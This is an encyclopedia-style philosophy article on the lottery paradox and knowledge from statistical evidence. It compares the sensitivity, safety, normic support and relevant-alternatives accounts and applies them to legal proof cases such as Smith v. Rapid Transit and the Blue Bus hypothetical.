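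Baumann (2004), in *Lotteries and Contexts*, doubts that attention to the chance of error is enough to make knowledge claims false. Like DeRose, he uses the example of a newspaper: even people who have in mind that it misreports one lottery result in 1,000 would say that a reader learns from it that her ticket lost. He also points out that Cohen thinks people can know things that are less than certain. But saying so about a particular case draws attention to its chance of error, and on Cohen's account that should make it false to say that the person knows.

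David Lewis, another contextualist, relies on more than attention. He holds that nobody may ignore a possibility that is actually the case, or one that saliently resembles it. One ticket does win, and Ana's winning would saliently resemble that, so nobody may ignore the possibility that she wins. In *Lotteries and Prefaces*, Benton objects that some lotteries have no winner on a given day. Lewis's explanation would not apply on those days, but ticket holders still don't seem to know that they have lost.

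Hawthorne's objection to contextualism concerns assertion. Suppose Bob properly asserts something in a relaxed conversation, while Sue discusses him in a stricter one. By her standard, she can truly say that Bob does not know it. Her conversation does not affect whether his assertion was proper, so it seems that she could also truly say "Bob properly asserted something he didn't know". Contextualists can reply that she should judge Bob's assertion by his own standard, but then they must explain why she cannot also use his standard when she says what he knows.

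Hawthorne is most sympathetic to the view that "know" has a fixed meaning but that a person's knowledge depends partly on her practical situation and on which possibilities she takes seriously. Ana may know that her ticket lost while she plans her budget and cease to know it when someone offers her a penny for the ticket. That explains why she should not sell. When nothing depends on the ticket, though, defenders of the view have to appeal to the thought of winning, which may weaken her belief too much for it to count as knowledge. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review objects that people ordinarily deny that she knows because they think her evidence is inadequate, not because she lacks confidence. It also seems wrong that two travellers with the same itinerary could differ in whether they know their plane stops in Chicago just because one has more to lose if it does not.

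### A thousand coins

Someone might still hope to be a sceptic about lotteries alone. Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne (2014), in *Knowing Against the Odds*, describe a case that makes this difficult. A man has 1,000 fair coins in a row. He will flip them in order and stop as soon as one lands heads. He will reach coin 1,000 only if the first 999 all land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 2<sup>999</sup>, or about 1 in 5 × 10<sup>300</sup>. In fact coin 2 will land heads. Before he starts, four claims about what you know seem true:

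1. You know that he will not flip coin 1,000.
2. For each coin after the first, if you know that he will not flip it, you know that the coin before it will not land tails.
3. For each coin, if you know that it will not land tails, you know that he will not flip it.
4. You do not know that he will not flip coin 1.

The second claim holds because he flips the next coin whenever one lands tails. The third seems right because a fair coin might land tails if he flips it, and the fourth is true because he will flip coin 1. But the first three together contradict the fourth. If you know that he will not flip coin 1,000, you know that coin 999 will not land tails, so you know that he will not flip coin 999, and so on down to coin 1.

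Dorr and colleagues reject the third claim. Suppose that coin 21 is the first one you know he will not flip. Then you know that coin 20 will not land tails, although it is fair and, for all you know, he will flip it. The probabilities make this less strange than it sounds. Coin 20 lands tails only if there are 20 tails in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. He flips it if the first 19 coins land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 524,288. If knowledge requires a chance of error below one in a million, you can know that coin 20 will not land tails without being able to know that he will not flip it. Rothschild and Spectre, in *At the threshold of knowledge*, argue that a threshold of this kind gives an independent reason to reject the third claim.

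People who deny that Ana knows will be tempted to reject the first claim instead. One could run a lottery with 999 coin flips by printing a different sequence of heads and tails on each of 2<sup>999</sup> tickets. The all-tails ticket would win on exactly the results that would bring the man to coin 1,000. If Williamson is right that no lottery is large enough for a ticket holder to know from the odds that she lost, it is hard to see how you could know that the man will not get that far. One could answer that 999 tails would be remarkable, unlike most other sequences, but then the holder of the all-tails ticket could know that it lost, while nearly everyone else in the lottery could not know that about their own tickets.

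Rejecting the first claim has serious consequences, too. Dorr and colleagues consider one leaf on a maple that sheds all its leaves every winter. People seem to know that it will be gone by February. Yet in any given hour the leaf will probably stay where it is. If it has a 99% chance of surviving each hour and February is 120 days away, its chance of lasting until then is less than one in a trillion. The leaf is like a long row of coins biased towards tails, so anyone who denies knowledge about the coins should deny it about the leaf. Retreating from knowledge to justified belief does not avoid the problem because, as Smith notes in *Coin trials*, a parallel argument threatens all justified beliefs about the future.

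### What an explanation of Ana's ignorance must leave alone

It is therefore not enough to find something wrong with Ana's belief about her ticket. Vogel considers two natural suggestions, and both also count directly against the driver's knowledge of where the car is. The first is that there is a real possibility that Ana is mistaken, which is also true of the driver. The second is that it is arbitrary to believe that one ticket lost when the evidence about the others is the same. "My car is where I parked it" likewise belongs to a set of similar claims, about the neighbour's car, the postman's car and so on, and the driver has good reason to think that at least one of them is false. Denying closure would not help, because neither objection involves deducing anything.

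A reason for denying that we know statistically backed claims must identify a fault that Ana's belief has and ordinary beliefs about parked cars, newspaper reports and autumn leaves lack. Otherwise, it would also rule out most everyday knowledge. This is hard even for well-developed theories. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues that safety theories, which require that a known belief could not easily have been false, have not yet explained why lottery beliefs fail this requirement when obvious cases of inductive knowledge meet it.

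## Conditions on knowledge that statistical evidence may fail

Many philosophers think Ana lacks knowledge because her belief fails a condition that knowledge requires besides truth and high probability. The main proposals for this condition are sensitivity, safety, normic support and the ability to rule out relevant alternatives.

Five cases make the proposals easier to compare. The belief is true in all of them.

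- Ticket: Ana believes that her ticket lost, and her only evidence is the odds.
- Newspaper: Ana believes this because the paper has printed a different winning number.
- Market share: someone believes that a Blue Bus hit Mrs Brown because Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses in town.
- Eyewitness: someone believes it because a second witness, who is right about 70% of the time in such matters, says that it was a Blue Bus.
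- DNA match: the police run DNA from a crime scene through a database and find a man with the same profile. An analyst believes that he left the sample, although nothing else connects him with the crime.

### Sensitivity

Robert Nozick made sensitivity central to his account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) define a person's belief that *p* as sensitive if and only if, had *p* been false, the person would most probably not have believed it.

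If Ana's ticket had won, there would still have been a million tickets and one winner, and she would still not have heard the result. Since she went by the odds alone, she would still have believed that she had lost, so her belief is insensitive. In the newspaper case, if she had won, the paper would most probably have printed her number and she would have believed that she had won, so her belief that she lost is sensitive.

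Enoch and colleagues give the two beliefs the same probability to show that the difference lies elsewhere. Their newspaper reader has one ticket in 1,000, and after she reads the newspaper the probability that she won is one in a million. This requires the newspaper to report about one win in every 1,000 as a loss, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a million. So if her ticket had won, the probability that she would still have believed it lost is about 0.001. For someone whose only evidence is the odds of a million-ticket lottery, that probability is 1. Selling more tickets makes a loss more probable, but someone who won would still have believed they lost with probability 1, which would explain why longer odds never give Ana knowledge.

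The definition includes "most probably" to avoid a problem with the usual theory of claims about what would have happened. On that theory, such a claim is true if it holds in the closest possible worlds, the ways things might have been that differ least from how they are. A world in which Ana won and the paper misprinted the number might be just as close as one in which she won and the paper printed it correctly. With "most probably", Enoch and colleagues only need the second to be much more probable.

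Sensitivity also fits what people say about Vogel's parked car. If the car had not been on Avenue A, the driver might well have parked it somewhere else, and he would have remembered that. If thieves had taken it, he would still have believed that nobody had. So his belief about where the car is can be sensitive even though his belief that nobody has taken it is not. Nozick accepted that closure therefore fails, despite the problems this causes.

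In Ernest Sosa's counterexample, someone who lives high up in a block of flats drops a bag down the rubbish chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He seems to know this. But if the bag were not going to arrive, it would be because it had snagged somewhere out of sight, and he would still believe that it was on its way. His belief is as insensitive as Ana's. The belief that a particular maple leaf will be gone by February is also insensitive, as are many other beliefs about the future.

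Enoch and colleagues avoid this objection by claiming only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, not that knowledge requires sensitivity. Enoch and Spectre (2019) later defend the account against further counterexamples in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. The weaker claim may be enough for their mainly legal purposes, but it does not explain why Ana lacks knowledge, because the man at the chute also has an insensitive belief and still knows where his bag is going.

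Di Bello's *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* raises a different objection to sensitivity. Two witnesses could give the same convincing testimony against Blue Bus, one of them honest and the other secretly paid by Red Bus. Only a belief based on the honest witness's testimony would be sensitive, though nobody in court could tell the two witnesses apart. This is awkward for sensitivity as a legal standard, but not as a condition on knowledge, because most philosophers accept that knowledge can depend on facts the believer is unaware of.

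### Safety

Sosa used the chute to argue for a different condition, safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it falsely on the same basis, which means that it is true in the close worlds where the person holds it on that basis. Sensitivity instead requires that the person not hold the belief in the closest worlds where it is false, however remote those worlds are. If the bag gets stuck only in remote worlds, the belief about the bag is safe despite being insensitive.

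Williamson also holds that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it in a similar case, a condition called safety. Duncan Pritchard uses safety to explain how a true belief can be too lucky to be knowledge, and he extends the condition to legal proof. *Knowledge and Legal Proof Between Modality and Explanation* (Mortini 2022) defends a version of safety for knowledge but rejects extending it to legal proof.

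To apply the condition to Ana, we keep her evidence the same and look at close worlds in which the draw goes differently. Suppose a machine picks the winning number by mixing numbered balls. Ana was very unlikely to win, but Pritchard points out that a world in which she wins is still close, because only a few balls would have had to fall slightly differently. So in some close worlds she believes that she lost and is wrong.

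This argument needs a measure of closeness other than probability. If closeness were probability, a one-in-a-million win would be further away than almost any ordinary mistake, and Ana's belief would be among the safest anyone has. Pritchard's remark suggests measuring closeness by how little would have to change. But one different keystroke can cause a misprint, just as one different ball can produce a win. A bag can catch on a rivet because it fell at a slightly different angle, and a thief can choose this car instead of the next one. If small physical changes make a world close, the beliefs about the newspaper, the chute and the car are unsafe too.

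If a defender of safety allows a few errors among the close worlds, the belief based on the newspaper counts as safe, but so does Ana's belief about her ticket, since she is wrong in an even smaller share of those worlds. A better reply is that good newspapers check their results, so several things have to go wrong together to produce an error. That may be true of many papers, but it is hardly true of DeRose's error-prone paper, and people still seem to learn scores from it.

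Williamson would reject the demand for an independent measure of closeness. He thinks we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can tell whether the belief is safe. On this view, safety could still be necessary for knowledge, but we could not use it to find out whether Ana knows, or to change the mind of anyone who thinks she does.

There is also an apparent counterexample in which a belief is safe but is not knowledge. Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, describes an "intergalactic" lottery in which any world with a different result is extremely far from the actual one. For example, the result might depend on an event in a distant galaxy billions of years ago that could not easily have gone otherwise. A ticket holder who concludes from the odds that she lost could not easily have been wrong, but she still does not seem to know. One could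 answer that her *method* is unsafe, because the holder of the winning ticket would reach a false belief by the same reasoning. Ochoa Echeverria argues that suitable lotteries are also counterexamples to versions of safety that consider the method's wider reliability. And if one false belief elsewhere is enough to make a method unsafe, reading results in a newspaper is also unsafe.

### Normic support

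Martin Smith's account replaces closeness with the need for an explanation. He adapts an example from Nelkin in which a computer picks its background colour at random whenever it starts up. One value in a million makes the screen red and all the others make it blue. The owner switches the computer on and goes into the next room. Bruce, who doesn't know how the computer chooses, then enters the room with the computer and sees a blue screen.

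The owner's belief that the screen is blue has a probability of 0.999999. Bruce's is presumably less probable, given how often people misperceive things, but he seems to know the colour and the owner does not. Smith's explanation starts from what would follow if each of them were wrong. If the screen looked blue to Bruce but was not, something must have interfered, such as odd lighting or a sudden problem with his eyes. If the owner was wrong, the computer happened to produce the red value, and no further explanation need exist.

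Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* turns this into a definition by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. Evidence *E* normally supports a claim *P* if and only if some world where *E* and *P* are both true is more normal than every world where *E* is true and *P* is false. Something can be normal in this sense without being frequent. If roadworks delay a man every evening for months, we can still say that he would normally be home by six, because each late arrival has an explanation and an arrival by six would not need one.

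In Ana's case, *E* is that a million tickets went into a fair draw with one winner, and *P* is that her ticket lost. In the most normal worlds where *E* is true, the draw is fair whether *P* is true or false, and the only difference is whether her number comes up. Neither result needs more explanation than the other, so the odds give *P* no normic support, and adding tickets would not change this. If *E* also includes the newspaper's report, *P* has normic support, because a win for Ana would mean that somebody made a mistake with the number. In the chute case, the proposition that the bag arrived also has normic support, because something must have stopped the bag if it did not arrive.

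This is a condition on justified belief, but Smith regards a justified belief as a good candidate for knowledge, one that will be knowledge if circumstances are favorable. He thinks Ana's belief that she lost is not even a candidate, whereas many philosophers think it is rational.

Normic support also carries over from separate claims to their conjunction, because if each claim is true in all the most normal worlds that fit the evidence, so is their conjunction. Smith can therefore keep multi-premise closure, which Hill and Schechter gave up, but he may have to accept very improbable conjunctions. If 1,000 independent newspaper reports each have normic support and a probability of 0.999, their conjunction also has normic support, though its probability is only about 0.37. He could add a probability threshold, as he suggests courts might, but the conjunction would then fall below the threshold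 and he would lose multi-premise closure.

Enoch and colleagues agree that good evidence is linked to mistakes that need explaining, but they find "calling for an explanation" too obscure to count as progress. They have a point, since the fall of the balls has a physical cause, just as a misprint does. Smith has to say that a win for Ana needs no *more* explanation than a win for anyone else, so much depends on how we describe the evidence. Suppose the driver's evidence includes the fact that thieves take one car in every thousand on Avenue A, more or less at random. The theft of his car would then seem to need no more explanation than the theft of another, so he would not be justified in believing that his car is where he left it. Smith could reply that a theft, unlike a car staying where it was left, always requires someone to act. That seems right, but it shows that the description of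 the evidence matters as much as the risk of theft.

The best-known objection to Smith's account concerns DNA. Di Bello discusses a Tennessee case, *State v Toomes*, in which the police found the defendant by searching a database. The court considered the probability that an unrelated person would match by coincidence, which ranged from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 185 billion depending on the population. If we set aside laboratory error and framing, the match could mislead only if two people shared a profile, and Smith agrees that this would need no special explanation. So the match does not normically support the claim that the defendant left the sample, however small the probability of a coincidental match.

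Di Bello argues that the same problem affects fingerprints and eyewitness identifications. Two people could happen to share a fingerprint pattern, and an eyewitness could pick out an innocent man who happened to look like the culprit. If a possible coincidence deprives DNA evidence of normic support, it should do the same to these other kinds of evidence, which would leave courts with little evidence to rely on.

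In *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, Smith stands by his verdict on DNA matches without other evidence, but denies that it applies as widely as Di Bello claims. He also mentions a weaker relation, approximate normic support. Evidence gives a claim this support if, were the claim false despite the evidence, the error would very probably have a special explanation. Suppose laboratory mistakes produce a false match for one innocent person in a million, and coincidence does so for one in 5 billion. Then all but about one in 5,000 false matches have a special explanation, so the DNA evidence meets this condition. Ana's belief about her ticket still does not, because if she won a fair lottery, it would be by chance.

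A drawback of the weaker relation is that the size of the lottery can matter, whereas one attraction of Smith's original condition was that it made no difference. If Ana is not completely certain that the lottery is fair, there is some tiny probability that somebody has rigged it in her favour. As the number of tickets grows, the probability that she wins by chance falls towards zero, while the probability of rigging need not fall as fast. In a large enough lottery, a win for her would therefore most probably have a special explanation, and the odds would give approximate normic support to the claim that she lost.

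### Relevant alternatives

The fourth condition, as Gardiner states it in *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, is that a person knows that *p* only if she can rule out the relevant alternatives to *p*. An alternative is any claim incompatible with *p*, and it is relevant if the person cannot properly ignore it.

Gardiner explains the idea with a father, Tim, who points out a zebra to his daughter at the zoo but cannot tell a zebra from an okapi. Zoos keep okapis, so that alternative is relevant and he does not know that the animal is a zebra. Then he reads the word "zebra" on a sign. He could still be looking at an okapi in a wrongly labelled pen, but that possibility is far-fetched enough to ignore. Evidence usually conflicts with only some of the more specific possibilities within an alternative, and the rest are too remote to matter.

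Newspaper reports work in the same way. Once Ana has read the result, her ticket can have won only if something specific went wrong, such as the paper misprinting the number or Ana misreading it. Perhaps she can ignore those possibilities. If she has only the odds, a win is improbable, but the odds do not narrow the alternative in this way, and an ordinary win remains consistent with everything she knows. If that alternative is relevant, she does not know that her ticket lost.

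The explanation depends on what makes an alternative relevant. David Lewis counts the possibility that a losing ticket wins as relevant because that ticket resembles the winning one, but, as Benton objected, this does not cover lotteries without a winner. Lewis also counts an alternative as relevant if the person believes it or is considering it. Gardiner rejects his account for legal purposes because it makes relevance depend on what people are thinking about. A defendant's guilt should not stop being proved because someone has thought of a new possibility. She wants fixed thresholds of remoteness instead.

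Gardiner judges whether an alternative is remote partly by an intuitive sense of which possibilities people can ignore. She notes that when we are unsure whether a possibility can be ignored, we also tend to be unsure whether the person knows. The theory predicts this correlation, but we would also expect it if people first decided whether someone knows and then called the alternatives relevant or irrelevant to match. In that case, relevance would explain nothing. The theory therefore needs an independent test of remoteness.

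The obvious candidates for that test come from the other accounts. If remoteness is improbability, Ana can ignore a win more easily than a misprint, which is the wrong result. If it is distance between possible worlds, the condition faces the same problem with the ball and the keystroke. If an alternative is remote when it would need a special explanation, the condition becomes normic support and has the same difficulty with DNA.

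Sarah Moss's account of legal proof includes a moral rule, which she calls the rule of consideration. It often requires us to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a statistical generalisation. If a juror has only statistics about a group, the rule makes the defendant's innocence a relevant alternative. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's account depends crucially on this rule and that we should reject it. Even if the rule is sound, it does not explain Ana's ignorance, because we do not wrong a lottery ticket by treating it as typical.

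### The four conditions applied to the five cases

An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on a disputed choice.

| Case | Sensitivity | Safety | Normic support | Relevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Fails | Fails* | Fails | Fails* |
| Newspaper | Passes | Passes* | Passes | Passes* |
| Market share | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Eyewitness | Passes* | Unclear* | Passes* | Unclear* |
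| DNA match | Passes | Passes* | Fails* | Unclear* |

In the ticket and newspaper cases, philosophers dispute how to measure closeness and how to test for relevance. The market-share belief fails whichever measure or test is used. It is insensitive, because Blue Bus would still own 80% of the buses if a red one had hit Mrs Brown. A red bus could easily have been responsible, whether "easily" refers to probability or to small physical changes, and nobody could reasonably ignore a 0.2 probability. A red bus's involvement also wouldn't need any special explanation.

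The eyewitness does less well on these conditions than people usually assume. If the bus had been red, she would still have said it was a Blue Bus with a probability of about 0.3. Enoch and colleagues count a belief based on her testimony as sensitive, but only on a generous reading of "most probably". Whether the belief is safe depends on what the 70% measures. If it is an average over good and bad views, perhaps she could not easily have been wrong if she had a good view this time, but she could if her view was typical. Whether anyone can ignore the possibility that she was mistaken depends on the same facts.

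The eyewitness does better on normic support. *When probability is not enough* (Oxford University Press) points out that a witness who wrongly blames Blue Bus must have lied, misremembered or hallucinated, and any of these would explain the error. Di Bello's worry about lookalikes does not apply if the two companies' buses are different colours. It would apply to a witness who picked a stranger out of a line-up, which is why the verdict has an asterisk.

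If somebody else had left the DNA sample, that person's profile would almost certainly have been different and the search would not have picked out the same man, so the analyst's belief is sensitive. The belief is safe if nobody else with that profile could easily have left the sample, but a closely related culprit might change that. It fails Smith's original normic condition and meets the approximate one. Ross notes that some accounts make an exception for statistics with tiny chances of error, including DNA statistics. Such an exception might match people's judgments about DNA, but it is hard to defend if a lottery with even longer odds gets no exception.

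Sensitivity gives the most natural pattern with the fewest disputed choices, but only because the table omits the rubbish chute case. Ochoa Echeverria thinks that, of the leading non-probabilistic conditions on justification, only normic support explains why people do not know lottery propositions. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* argues that safety, normic and relevant alternatives accounts of legal proof all fall short.

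### Knowledge from probability

Normic support also has trouble with random processes other than lotteries. Suppose someone is about to flip 100 fair coins. A run of 100 heads needs no more explanation than any other sequence, so on Smith's view nobody is justified in believing that there will be fewer than 100 heads. By closure, nobody is justified in believing that the number will be anywhere near 50. Smith tentatively accepts this in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, but he recognizes that the same reasoning may threaten what people seem to learn about temperatures and weights from thermometers and scales, which are subject to random noise that behaves much like a series of coin flips.

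Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, keep the idea that knowledge rules out abnormal possibilities, but they define normality by probability. Their account has four steps:

1. Choose a question, such as "Who will win?", and give each possible answer its probability on the evidence. The more probable an answer is, the more normal it is.
2. Give each answer a *typicality*, which is the total probability of all the answers that are no more probable than it is, including the answer itself.
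3. Choose a threshold *t*, such as 0.99. Answer *A* is sufficiently more normal than answer *B* if 1 − (typicality of *B* ÷ typicality of *A*) is at least *t*.
4. A person can know that *B* is false if the true answer is sufficiently more normal than *B*. (Goodman and Salow also consider a slightly different version of this step.)

In a lottery where everyone holds one ticket, all the answers to "Who will win?" are equally probable, so each has a typicality of 1. Since 1 − 1/1 is 0, no answer is sufficiently more normal than any other. Ana therefore cannot know that she lost, however many tickets there are.

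The row of 1,000 coins gives a different result. The probability that the first head comes on flip *n* is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, and the typicality of that answer is 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. In the example, coin 2 lands heads, so the true answer has a typicality of 1/2. With a threshold of 0.99, this rules out a first head on flip 9 or later. You can therefore know that the man will not flip coin 1,000, or even coin 10. By similar reasoning, someone using a noisy scale can know that an object's weight is within a certain range of the reading.

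So the account gives the usual verdict about Ana without the sceptical results about coins and scales. But Goodman and Salow point out an odd consequence when people hold different numbers of tickets. Alice has 999 tickets, and each of a million other entrants has 1,000. The question is who will win, and the threshold is again 0.99. Alice's win is slightly less probable than any other answer, so its typicality is its own probability, about one in a million. Every other answer has a typicality of 1, because no answer is more probable. The calculation gives 1 − 0.000001, or 0.999999, well above the threshold. So if Alice is going to lose, one can know that she will, but one cannot know this of any entrant with 1,000 tickets.

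This looks even stranger if we add Bob, a loser with 1,001 tickets. One could know that Alice will lose but not that Bob will, even though their holdings differ by only two tickets in about a billion. Goodman and Salow prefer a stricter rule, on which *A* must also be sufficiently more *probable* than *B*, meaning that 1 − (probability of *B* ÷ probability of *A*) must be at least *t*. For Alice and an entrant with 1,000 tickets, this value is 1 − 999/1,000, or 0.001, so her win is no longer ruled out.

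The stricter rule removes the odd result about Alice, but it still allows some knowledge based on the odds. If Alice had ten tickets and her rivals 1,000 each, the figure would be exactly 0.99 and one could know that she would lose. The rule also makes a ticket holder's knowledge depend on how the other tickets are distributed. Suppose Ana holds one ticket out of a billion. If everyone else also has one, she cannot know that she will lose, but if they each have 1,000, she can, even though her chance of winning is the same. Some people may accept this, since in the second lottery she has a special reason to rule herself out. But anyone who agrees with Williamson that odds alone never let a ticket holder know she will lose must reject it.

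Smith's objection uses a lottery in which 100 coin flips pick the winner and each ticket has a different sequence of heads and tails. Suppose Ana's sequence contains 59 heads and Ben's contains 58. If the question is how many heads there will be, and the threshold is 0.9, Goodman and Salow's original rule justifies the belief that the number will be between 42 and 58. Ana is then justified in believing that her ticket will lose but not that Ben's will. It seems she should offer to swap tickets, and perhaps even pay him to do so, though both tickets have exactly the same chance of winning. The stricter rule does not help much, because at the same threshold it only moves the upper limit from 58 heads to 60, and the same problem arises for tickets with 60 and 61.

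In another of Smith's examples, Ana discovers that each coin has a yellow dot on one side, heads for some coins and tails for others. She can now also ask how many dots will show, and she has as much reason to expect between 42 and 58 dots as between 42 and 58 heads. If half the dots are on heads sides and she asks about both numbers together, the original rule justifies only the wider range of 40 to 60 for each. Learning about the irrelevant dots has therefore changed what she can truly say she is justified in believing about the number of heads.

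Goodman and Salow can reply that what people count as knowing, or justifiably believing, depends on the question under discussion. If Ana asks which sequence will come up, all the sequences are equally probable and she has no reason to prefer Ben's ticket. Smith answers that this strains the connection between justified belief and rational action, because whether it is wise to swap tickets should not depend on which question someone has raised. This serious difficulty also affects the original lottery. If the question is "Did Ana's ticket win?" rather than "Who won?", there are only two answers, and the less probable one has a typicality of one in a million. Relative to that question, Ana knows that her ticket lost.

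The same holds for any true claim that is probable enough, provided the question is just whether it is true. If Blue Bus owned 99.5% of the buses, someone who asked which company was responsible could know it was Blue Bus, but someone who asked which individual bus was responsible could not rule out any of them. Goodman and Salow say one might deny that any context supplies such yes-or-no questions, and they call the problem of what determines the question urgent.

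## Verdicts based on statistics alone in court

### Smith v. Rapid Transit

The Blue Bus case goes back to *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1945. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour. She turned right to avoid it and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair".

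She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. Its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 on a thirty-minute run, so one of its buses should have been on the road at about the right time, coming from the right direction. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, which took the decision away from the jury, and the higher court agreed. The franchise did not stop private or chartered buses from using Main Street, so the court regarded the bus's ownership as conjecture. The mathematical chances perhaps favoured Smith somewhat, but she also had to give the people deciding the case an "actual belief" in her claim.

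Smith offered no percentages, and nobody in court knew how many chartered buses used Main Street at one in the morning. Later writers added the percentages, the second company and the colours. Krauss's *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* quotes Schauer's version, in which the victim can prove that the bus was blue, that the Blue Bus Company operates 80% of the town's blue buses and that Red Bus operates the rest.

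Smith's case is in some ways closer to an example that Ross calls Monopoly Bus in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*. In that example, only one company runs a regular service on the route, and camera records show that private individuals own just 1 in 10,000 of the buses passing through. Ross uses it to suggest that people do not object to every verdict based on statistics. If Smith had had those camera records, the court could not have called the ownership of the bus conjecture, though it might still have insisted on actual belief. Because Smith had no good statistics, the decision is weak evidence that courts reject them.

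### The paradox under the two standards of proof

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove, each on the balance of probabilities, that she suffered harm, that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it and that the breach caused the harm. Here, a case rests on statistics alone if statistics are the only support for one of these claims, as they are for causation in Blue Bus.

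Under the federal jury instructions that Krauss collects, jurors are to accept a claim if it is more likely true than not. The instructions do not mention knowledge. A probability of 0.80 easily meets this standard. If Blue Bus caused 80 of 100 accidents like Mrs Brown's, courts would make 20 mistakes by always blaming the company and 80 by always dismissing the claim.

The criminal version of the paradox has higher probabilities. In a case Ross adapts from the philosopher Smith, looters strip an electronics shop of its televisions during a riot. Of the 100 sets taken from the shop that day, 99 are stolen and one is paid for, without a receipt. The police stop Joel, who is carrying one of the sets and says he bought it. Convicting everyone carrying one of these televisions would punish one innocent person, while acquitting them all would free 99 thieves. Even if a false conviction is ten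 times as bad as a false acquittal, convicting them all would do much less harm by this count. Yet most people who consider the case think a court should not convict Joel.

The paradox assumes that the civil standard means a probability above 0.5 and that the statistic measures the strength of the evidence. In *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, Allen and Smiciklas (2022) credit the legal scholar Michael Pardo with the response that these assumptions may be false. The second is doubtful in real trials. A plaintiff who offers only a market share may not have looked for drivers' logs or a dented bus, or may have looked and found something unhelpful. Either possibility should make a court less confident than the market share suggests. This is a good reason to dismiss many real claims, but the philosophers' cases stipulate that there is nothing else to find. Allen and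 Smiciklas think such stipulations make the cases useless as guides to law, though they are still useful for asking what the statistic itself can support.

### Causal connection, knowledge and belief

Thomson's explanation is that a market share has no appropriate causal connection with the accident. She also thought this connection protects a verdict from luck. A jury that relies on a market share can be right only by luck, whereas individualised evidence is supposed to guarantee the truth of what it supports. "Guarantee" is too strong for ordinary testimony, since witnesses make mistakes, but the causal test can be kept without requiring a guarantee.

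Krauss does not dispute that statistics lack the properties philosophers have identified, but he objects that nobody has shown why a court should require them. The main purpose of a trial is to find out what happened, and ignoring any evidence harms the victims of crimes and accidents. If a causal connection is necessary for knowledge but does not make verdicts more accurate, those who want courts to require one have to explain why it justifies the extra errors.

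Sarah Moss answers that legal proof requires knowledge. The civil standard poses an obvious difficulty, because a court can properly find for a plaintiff whose claim is only 60% likely, even though nobody then knows that the claim is true. Moss replies that people can know probabilistic claims as well as non-probabilistic ones. In a civil case the court must know that the defendant is *probably* liable, and in a criminal case it must know that guilt is beyond a reasonable doubt. On her account, both standards require knowledge, but the criminal standard is still more demanding.

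But this solution makes the statistical cases harder to explain. If Ana can know from the odds that her ticket probably lost, it seems that a juror could know from the market share that Blue Bus is probably liable. Moss needs her rule of consideration to explain why the juror lacks this knowledge. This moral rule often requires people to keep in mind that someone may be an exception. Smartt argues that the rule is doubtful for several reasons and that without it the account may be neither plausible nor attractive. His objection is serious because the theory of probabilistic knowledge does not by itself forbid a verdict against Blue Bus.

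The rule also seems better suited to people than to companies. According to Krauss, Moss counts among her account's strengths that it explains why verdicts against prisoners and rodeo spectators seem especially intolerable, compared with verdicts against drug manufacturers. That may be the right comparison, but it makes Blue Bus harder for the rule to explain, because the defendant there is also a company.

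Lara Buchak's explanation uses belief instead of knowledge. She argues that people should blame someone only if they believe outright that the person did wrong, and that naked statistical evidence often produces high confidence without belief. A jury that convicts takes a stand on whether the defendant is guilty, so confidence is not enough. Her view is close to the Massachusetts court's demand for actual belief, but it works less well for civil cases like the one that court was deciding, because civil courts need not blame anyone. As Krauss points out, one prominent theory holds that the purpose of accident law is to reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them.

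Accounts that require knowledge, safety or sensitivity also have trouble with honest mistakes. Suppose several convincing witnesses independently identify the defendant and nothing contradicts them, but they are all wrong. The court does not know that the defendant is guilty, and its verdict is neither sensitive nor, on the usual definition, safe. Ross thinks the court was arguably entitled, and even obliged, to convict. A defender of the knowledge account could say that the court broke the rule but had an excuse, as Williamson says of a speaker who reasonably thought she knew. Michael Blome-Tillmann suggests the weaker requirement that courts rely only on evidence that raises the probability that they know. Ross doubts that this excludes statistics, since a statistic that gives some justification for a claim might also make knowledge of it more likely.

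### Incentives and fairness

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher agree with Krauss that courts should not value knowledge for its own sake. They ask why anyone would prefer a legal system that meets some philosophical condition to a more accurate one. They answer that sensitive evidence helps the law influence behaviour.

In Gatecrasher, a spectator at the rodeo is deciding whether to pay or climb the fence. If courts accept the attendance figures as proof, and he expects most of the others to climb, the organisers can win against him whether or not he pays, so a ticket costs him money without protecting him from a lawsuit. If courts insist on evidence such as a photograph of him on the fence, he can avoid liability by paying. The statistical rule may produce fewer errors given how people behave, but it removes a reason to behave well.

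The argument is much weaker for Blue Bus. Suppose courts hold Blue Bus liable whenever nobody can identify the bus. Blue Bus still has a reason to train its drivers well, because each accident they avoid saves it a payment. Red Bus loses its incentive, because it never pays for these accidents. But if courts reject the statistics, neither company pays for them, so both have less reason to be careful.

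Ross adds that defendants can respond in other ways, such as a bus company installing location trackers on its vehicles or a customer insisting on a receipt. Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, also doubts that cases like Blue Bus are common enough to affect how companies set their safety standards. If such cases are too rare to do so, the argument cannot rely on real changes in behaviour. That criticism seems right for isolated accidents, but less so for large groups of similar claims, where the parties know in advance what evidence there will be.

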